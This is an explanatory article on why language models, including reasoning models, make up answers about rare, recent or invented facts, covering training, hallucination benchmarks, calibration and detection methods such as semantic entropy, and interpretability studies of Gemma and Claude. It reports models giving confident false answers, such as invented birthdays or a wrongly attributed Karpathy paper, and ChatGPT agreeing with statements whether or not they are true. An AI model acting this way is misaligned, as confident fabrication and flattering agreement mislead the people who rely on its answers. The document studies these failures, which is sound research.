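# Why language models, including reasoning models, make up answers at the edge of what they learned in training

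## What it means for a model to answer beyond its training knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they can answer a wide range of factual questions without looking anything up. When a question goes beyond what a model learned in training, the model often gives a plausible but false answer, such as a wrong name or date. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. They have persisted through several generations of models and still occur in "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

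### How a model acquires facts

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Developers set the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages for general readers.

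In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely in that position. The network learns facts through these adjustments; no one enters them directly. "Paris" becomes a likely continuation of "the capital of France is" because thousands of documents continue that way, while a fact that occurs in one document leads to only one or two small adjustments.

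Post-training then turns the resulting "base model" into a model that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and the algorithm rewards the better ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

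Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such training run in *Olmo 3*. The base version of their larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days to train, most of them spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Post-training took about nine days. It included preference tuning, which teaches the model to favour the better of two responses, followed by reinforcement learning. During the reinforcement learning, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.7% to 78.1%, while its accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects, fell from 37.0% to 30.9%. Practice at reasoning evidently does not teach a model new facts, but the drop is only weak evidence that this model forgot any. Preference tuning had just raised the PopQA score from 33.1%, and such swings may reflect changes in how the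 model answers.

As for where the facts are, most research points to the network's feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which alternate with the "attention" layers that gather relevant information from the rest of the text. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat a fact as a pair of vectors, or lists of numbers: a key, which stands for something like "capital of France", and a value, which stands for "Paris". Write *g*(*k*) for what the layer puts out when it receives key *k*. The layer stores the fact if

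*g*(*k*) · *v*(right) > *g*(*k*) · *v*(other)

for every other value, where the dot is a measure of how well two vectors match. The difference between the two sides is the margin. Garcia and colleagues found, in small networks with artificial facts, that a margin just above zero is not enough in practice, because the attention layers pass on a slightly inaccurate key and the other stored facts interfere. A fact can therefore sit in the weights and still fail to come out. It is also worth noticing that some value always matches best, even for a key that the layer never stored. Nothing in this arrangement returns an empty result, so a model has to acquire the habit of admitting ignorance separately.

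A model's memory is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carries over to a model with 32 billion parameters, its total memory is about 14 gigabytes, or about a fiftieth of a bit for each token the Olmo model was trained on. Much of the training text is repetitive or follows general patterns, so it takes little room. Specific facts do not compress in this way, as Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A model may guess that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year from those 500 or so still takes about nine bits of information that reasoning cannot supply. Li tested models of known size on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy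 rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one genuine work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

A reasoning model has the same kind of memory, but before its final answer it writes itself a text called a chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning to make these texts longer and more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained why this fitted. A reasoning system checked a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean. It could test each candidate because the riddle supplied the clues, whereas a question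 about who wrote an obscure paper gives the model no way to check a name. A chain of thought can sometimes bring out a name that a short answer misses, but it cannot deduce one that the weights lack.

### Four kinds of question

It helps to sort factual questions by what the training text contained about them. A well-known fact appears many times and in many wordings, while a niche fact is real but appears rarely. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD*, a test of hallucination in long conversations, that what counts as niche depends on the model, because training data differ.

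Other questions concern something more recent than the training data. Developers stop collecting text at a cutoff date, usually months before release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, and GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with a cutoff at the end of August 2025. Finally, testers ask about fabricated items, which are people, papers or things they have invented, so no true answer exists.

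Research papers are a convenient example. The 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and is among the most cited papers in computer science. "The demographic and serological characteristics of COVID-19 convalescent plasma donors" is the main title of a real medical paper with six citations. "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" is a fake title that Fan and colleagues made up. They used it and the medical paper's title in their tests.

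Suppose someone asks a model who wrote each paper. We expect it to give the names for the transformer paper. For the plasma paper, it could either give the names or admit that it doesn't know. For the metamaterials paper, it should admit that it doesn't know or say that no such paper seems to exist. A reader unfamiliar with the two obscure titles couldn't tell from the wording which one is real. A real paper published after the training cutoff would be even harder, because it has left no more trace in the model's weights than an invented one.

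A model's knowledge boundary is the blurred line between what it can and cannot answer correctly from its weights. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) places a piece of knowledge inside the observable boundary only if the model answers correctly under every wording tested. It separately classifies knowledge as "prompt-sensitive" if it is in the parameters but comes out only under some wordings. The names of the plasma paper's authors might be prompt-sensitive knowledge for one model and missing from another, and a single failed question would not distinguish the two cases.

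### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a specific false or unsupported statement that a model gives without any sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At least two of these had to be wrong because they contradict each other, and in fact all three were, since the correct date is in autumn.

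Researchers define hallucination differently. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model gives it with confidence. If the model marks the answer as a guess, they consider it a hypothesis, and the reader can treat it as one. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the source the model cites for it does not support it. Many tests simply count wrong answers.

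Two other failures often go by the same name. One is contradicting a supplied document. If a user gives the model the plasma paper, asks for a summary and gets a figure that is not in it, the model has mishandled the text, and the error is little evidence of what it remembers. The other is an error of logic. Fan and colleagues give the example of 1+1=3, where no fact is missing but the reasoning is faulty. In a long chain of thought, logical errors can be hard to tell apart from invented facts, since sound logic may start from an invented premise. The remedies differ, because more careful reasoning can fix a bad deduction but cannot supply the name of an author the model doesn't know.

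### Measuring hallucination

A model answering a factual question from memory can be right, be wrong, or abstain by saying it does not know. Older tests often reported only the share of right answers, which scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, counts the three outcomes separately. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover 42 topics, from law to software. The model has no search tool, and its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the responses.

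One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. A small third category covers partially correct answers, such as 25, which is accurate but not precise enough. On a question that asks for a name, a reply that admits ignorance and then mentions two possible names counts as an abstention, even if one of them is correct.

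Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The denominator excludes every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) keeps this definition.

Take a model that faces 1,000 questions, gets 500 right and 250 wrong, and abstains on 250. Its hallucination rate is 250 out of 500, or 50%, although it gives a wrong answer to only 25% of all the questions. A second imaginary model, which knows more and hardly ever abstains, brings out how far the figures can diverge:

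| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong | 250 | 180 |
| Abstained | 250 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 25% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 18% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 90% |

Model B gives its users fewer false answers than model A does. But when model B does not have the right answer, it almost always makes one up, so a person who mostly asks about niche facts would be better off with model A. Artificial Analysis bases its overall ranking on another figure, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, which is 25 for model A and 62 for model B.

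Press accounts have often misstated the definition of the hallucination rate. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers, then credits one model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to an impossible 142% of the questions. The rate is actually the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. This model did not answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of the whole test. The technology site The Decoder described the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which taken literally would always be 100%.

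### Calibration and discrimination

To abstain when it should, a model needs a signal that distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. The usual candidate is a confidence score, either a percentage the model states or a number researchers compute from its output probabilities. Such a score can be good or bad in two respects.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Because its confidence is the same for the transformer paper and the metamaterials paper, a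 rule to abstain below a certain confidence would make it answer either every question or none.

A second model is also right on 600 questions out of 1,000, but it reports 90% confidence on half of them and 30% on the rest. It gets 450 of the first half and 150 of the second right, so it too is perfectly calibrated. A rule to abstain below 50% removes 350 of its 400 errors but also loses 150 right answers. A model can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated, for example if it reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong.

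The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The model with constant 60% confidence scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and the one with two levels of confidence scores about 0.81.

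Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for factual questions and found that most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95 and above.

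## 2022 to 2024: rare facts and the first tests of whether models know what they know

In 2022, researchers began to measure which facts language models fail to learn and whether the models can identify those gaps. Their methods are still in use, but later work has changed how people interpret several of the results.

### How often a fact appears in training

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much more models know about famous subjects than obscure ones. They took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the training documents that could have taught a model each answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The program that recognised such names took about three weeks to process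 2.1 terabytes of text.

The count is rough, because when the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to give the answer, and another 27% contained something useful. Even so, accuracy followed the count closely. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

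People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained another from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had only a few, because the first model had already failed on most of them. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall. This makes the size of the drop less certain than its direction.

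Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a simpler measure of rarity, the number of monthly visits to a subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, the test on which the Olmo model's score later fell during reinforcement learning. Its roughly 14,000 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and cover 16 types of relationship, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

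Even 19% may overstate what GPT-3 had learned about those subjects, because models sometimes guess correctly. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models could use clues in the question, such as a surname that suggests a nationality. When a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour.

Both teams then gave the models text to read. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that was given one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia did better than the much larger GPT-3 answering from memory. The small model could evidently understand the questions and find the answers on a page, but it had lacked the facts.

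### The hope that scale would close the gap

Earlier studies had found that larger models answer more factual questions correctly, but Mallen and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%.

Kandpal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from scale. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. But the rise was so slow that extending the line to human accuracy gave a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead. Both figures are so far beyond the data that they support little more than the conclusion that the gap would not close soon. The teams defined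 rarity differently, which may explain part of their disagreement about how much scale helps.

Collecting more text did not look promising either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that the same facts tended to be well covered in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Combining collections would therefore mostly repeat what was already common.

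The broad pattern has lasted. Li (2026) again found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, and the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge despite better average performance. The explanation has changed more, because Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that leading models have stored most of the rare facts they were tested on but often fail to recall them.

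### Asking a model whether it knows

A model that lacks a fact could still be reliable if it recognised that it didn't know. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for this ability in models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models.

In one set of experiments, the model first answered a question. The researchers then put its answer into a new prompt and asked whether it was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They recorded the probability that the model assigned to "(A)" as the next token, rather than asking it for a percentage, and called this number P(True).

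Without examples in the prompt, the models gave most answers scores close to 50%, and calibration was poor. It became reasonably good once the prompt contained 20 worked examples. For short answers, showing the model several other answers it had produced to the same question also helped. In one such prompt, the question was who the third president of the United States was, and the listed answers were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then had to judge whether Monroe was correct. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right considerably more often than its answers overall.

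The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. This is probably because a model produces a wrong answer when its weights make that answer likely, and it then uses the same weights to judge the answer.

In the other experiments, the model estimated whether it knew the answer to a question before proposing one. Kadavath and colleagues called this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". To train it, they had a model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times and used the fraction of correct answers as the target. They then added a small extra output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict these targets. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they placed the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had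 used questions without articles.

How well did this carry over to new subjects? The researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and another on four kinds of task, leaving out school mathematics problems. These are the AUROCs for separating questions the model could mostly answer from those it could not:

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
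|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but only slightly to stories, where the model gave low scores to nearly everything. Calibration suffered more than discrimination. On arithmetic, for instance, the trivia-trained model ranked the questions well but was often underconfident. Neither version had trained on school mathematics, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.75 there suggests that varied training helps on unfamiliar tasks, though it leaves many mistakes.

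A model could predict its own failures fairly well by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without drawing on anything specific to its own memory. To check whether P(IK) also reflects what a particular model knows, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on model A's. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but a difference of five to seven percentage points is small when one model knows the answer and the other does not.

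Later results were less encouraging than the paper's title. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested P(True) on six open instruction-tuned models and found an average AUROC of 0.70. Their classifier based on the idea behind P(IK) reached 0.69 and did worse on subjects outside its training.

Kadavath and colleagues had also found that self-evaluation improved with model size, which suggested that larger models would become better at admitting ignorance. But a model that evaluates its own answers well can still answer when it should abstain. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, a test with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, Jung and Gonen (2026) found that larger models and reasoning models were often no better at abstaining than smaller general-purpose ones.

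### Asking a model to check its answer

By 2023, several papers had reported that models improve their answers when asked to review them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a flaw in some of these experiments. The earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review, so a model that was already right had no opportunity to switch to a wrong answer.

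Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without using an answer key to determine when the model should stop. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again. The test closest to recall from memory was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4 got 49 of 100 questions right at first. With the key, it got 59 right. Without the key, it got 49 right after one review and 43 after two.

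Accuracy also fell on other tests. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89% on school mathematics after reviewing its answers twice, and the older GPT-3.5 dropped from about 76% to 38% on multiple-choice common-sense questions after one review. Asking the models to find problems in their answers seems to have led them to abandon correct ones. The HotpotQA result is weak evidence by itself, since it changed by only six questions. Most of the study concerns reasoning, but a remembered fact should be no easier to correct, because the model has nothing to check it against.

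The models in these experiments reviewed an answer only when someone asked them to. Reasoning models, which arrived about a year later, check their answers within the chain of thought.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had better results by changing what the model was asked. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
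2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions, in most versions without seeing the draft.
4. It revises the draft in light of the new answers.

In one example, a model asked for politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton, but when given the verification question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly answered Chicago. It could produce the fact when asked directly but had not used it while writing the list. This was common across 56 questions that asked for people in some profession born in some city. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, whereas the model answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly.

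The best version of the method cut the number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The share of correct names doubled to 36%. When the model could see its draft while checking, the share reached only 29%, because the model tended to repeat its earlier mistakes. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement whether or not it was true.

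In the biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By a rough calculation, the average biography kept about nine correct facts, while the number of wrong ones fell from about seven to fewer than four.

Simply telling a model to think step by step had no such benefit. In the test with lists of names, it raised the number of right names a chat model gave from 0.55 to 0.75 but more than doubled the number of wrong ones, from 3.93 to 8.92.

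Chain-of-Verification works when the model can answer the short question correctly. If the model never learned an obscure politician's birthplace, the short question only produces another guess. In the biography test, a system with web search still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in specialised fields such as engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answer.

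### Comparing many answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, so its answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and at one it uses its probabilities unchanged.

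Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explained why variation between a model's answers to the same prompt should help show whether it knows a fact. A model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi gives most of the probability to "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model may produce a different one each time.

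Researchers had GPT-3 write encyclopedia articles on 238 subjects, mostly people, and checked all 1,908 sentences for accuracy. They found that 27% were fully accurate. GPT-3 then produced 20 more versions of each article at a temperature of one. In the most successful form of the test, ChatGPT judged whether each new version supported each original sentence. A sentence's score was the share of versions that didn't support it, so a sentence supported by 18 of the 20 scored 0.1. Averaged over each article, these scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

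The method needs only the model's text, so it also works for models whose internal numbers are not public. But its first test left out much of the hardest material, because Manakul and colleagues chose subjects from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia articles in their collection to avoid very obscure ones.

Farquhar and colleagues turned the comparison of answers into a single measure of uncertainty. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, but applied directly to text it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Their semantic entropy sorts the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, and another language model or a specialised program makes that judgement. In the simplest version,

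semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the sampled answers in group *c* and the sum runs over all the groups. The standard version also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer, but the two performed similarly. The choice of logarithm affects only the units, which are bits here.

Suppose we ask a model ten times when a small university was founded. Its answers might be scattered, with 1962 given three times, 1958 twice and five other years once each, or nearly unanimous, with 1962 given nine times and 1958 once.

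| Answer | Scattered: count | Contribution | Nearly unanimous: count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 3 | 0.521 | 9 | 0.137 |
| 1958 | 2 | 0.464 | 1 | 0.332 |
| Five other years | 1 each | 1.661 | 0 | 0 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | **2.65** | | **0.47** |

In the scattered case, for example, 1962 contributes −0.3 × log₂ 0.3, or 0.521 bits, to the total. Ten identical answers would give a total of 0 bits, and ten different answers would give the maximum of 3.32. A system set to abstain above 1 bit would withhold its answer in the scattered case and answer 1962 in the other. It would also have abstained when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, for which a model gave three contradictory dates.

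The program can group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The program put these compatible answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

Averaged over five sets of questions and six models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without the grouping by meaning scored 0.69, about the same as P(True). Farquhar and colleagues also tried semantic entropy on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. The method again did better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. This test was small, but it came closer to testing niche facts than the one in *SelfCheckGPT*.

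### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy depends only on the shares of the answers, so it can be calculated without the university's founding year, which the worked example does not give. For the ten nearly unanimous answers, it is 0.47 whether the right year is 1962, which would make nine of them correct, or 1958, which would make nine wrong.

Sampling draws repeatedly from the same probabilities. When nothing in training favoured one year over another, the probabilities are spread out and the guesses vary, so the method catches them. But if the weights strongly favour one wrong year, the model will keep repeating it, and drawing more samples won't expose the error.

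Farquhar and colleagues state that they designed the method only for "confabulations". They define these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail, such as the random numbers used in sampling, can change them. They distinguish confabulations from mistakes that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data, such as common misconceptions.

The shortcuts that Mallen and colleagues noticed could also lead a model to make a consistent error, even if it never read a false statement. If a model infers from an obscure painter's surname that he was Italian, it may say so in all ten samples. The semantic entropy would then be zero, even if the painter was Swiss and the model had learned nothing about him.

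Simhi and colleagues (2025) are among those who have documented such confident errors. Yona and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model's internal state often lacks the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling already misses some mistakes, and if Yona and colleagues are right, methods that look inside the network would be limited too.

It is less clear how common confident errors are. Farquhar and colleagues thought that arbitrary guesses were a major source of mistakes, because semantic entropy did better than a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This is some evidence, but the classifier may have been poor. An AUROC of 0.79 also does not show what share of the remaining mistakes are consistent, because correct answers can vary from sample to sample and so look uncertain.

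Yona and colleagues call an error that a model makes with real confidence an "honest mistake". Teaching the model to express uncertainty would not prevent such mistakes, because it is not uncertain when it makes them. They think only more knowledge can reduce them.

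## Late 2024 to 2025: how a network decides that it can answer

Most of the early tests judged a model by what it wrote. From late 2024, researchers also traced what happens inside the network between reading a question and answering or declining to answer. They found internal activity that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and evidence that it affects whether a model answers. Later studies disagree about how much this activity normally affects that decision.

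### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. When a direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as basketball, they call it a feature.

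To measure how strongly a direction is present, researchers multiply each number in the list by the matching number in the direction and add the results. If the list were just 3 and 1, and the direction were 0.6 and 0.8, the strength would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, or 2.6. In a method called steering, researchers can turn the feature up by adding a multiple of the direction to the list. Adding five times the direction changes the list to 6 and 5 and raises the strength to 7.6. They can also turn a feature down or remove it. If the model's answers then change, the direction can influence them.

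A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a large dictionary of directions:

list ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *d* is a direction, each *a* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. The sum never matches the original list exactly. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so almost all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers then read the passages in which a direction is active and label it with their interpretation.

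### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to test whether a network recognizes a name from its training. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models complete facts about them. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

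For each feature, they then looked at the last token of every name and calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. To avoid features that recognise only one kind of name, such as basketball players, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of item and chose the feature for which that score was highest. They made the same calculation in reverse to find a feature for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

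They tested the effect of these features on 100 questions about unknown items, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already abstained on some of them. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the model abstained on nearly all of the questions. The same change also made it abstain on a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in that feature's direction, abstentions fell sharply.

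Turning up the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unaltered model abstained on the same question. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affected recall. In Gemma, certain attention heads (parts of an attention layer) move facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

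Ferrando and colleagues had found the features using the base model, before post-training had taught it to abstain. Pre-training had evidently produced a way of recognising names, which post-training then seems to have connected to abstaining.

### Abstaining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gets from recognising a name to giving an answer. They built a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million features. This let them draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows how features raised or lowered each other's activity on the way to the next token. The replacement only approximates the real network, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in Claude itself.

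One of their examples used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball", which is reasonable because a sport usually follows those words. When they asked the question in a chat, Claude apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The graph for the chat showed two competing paths. In one, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport. The other, stronger path ran through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a question or admits that it lacks information. These features received input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, so abstaining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem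 to become active whenever a name appears, further strengthened the push to abstain.

With Michael Jordan, the same "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive because features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the default. The path that named a sport then determined Claude's answer, "Basketball".

If this account is right, changing the "known answer" features should change the outcome. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these features up while Claude processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the features down in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

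Other tests fitted this explanation less well. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan, and many changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published came from these successes.

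### A familiar name without the requested fact

The same study includes a hallucination that occurred without steering. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

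For Batson, the "known answer" features were inactive, so the model abstained by default. For Karpathy, several of these features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model abstained on Karpathy too.

The features had responded to Karpathy's name, which is a poor indication of whether the network can recall one of his papers. A familiar name can therefore switch off the refusal even when the requested fact is missing. Once the model has started to answer, it produces the most plausible answer it can find, which for a deep-learning researcher is a famous deep-learning paper. The information it does have about the person makes the made-up answer more convincing.

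This is a single case, but it suggests that questions about obscure details of familiar subjects should be especially likely to draw made-up answers. Behavioural tests in 2026 examined this prediction using niche facts and fabricated items. The case also suggests that a model could make the opposite mistake and decline to answer because a name is unfamiliar, even though the fact is in its weights.

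*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides broader evidence that recognising a name differs from knowing the facts. The study covered twelve models from four families, with questions about 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 fabricated ones. Brzezinka trained probes, which are simple classifiers of a network's internal activity, on the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. The probes could separate real names from fabricated ones in every family.

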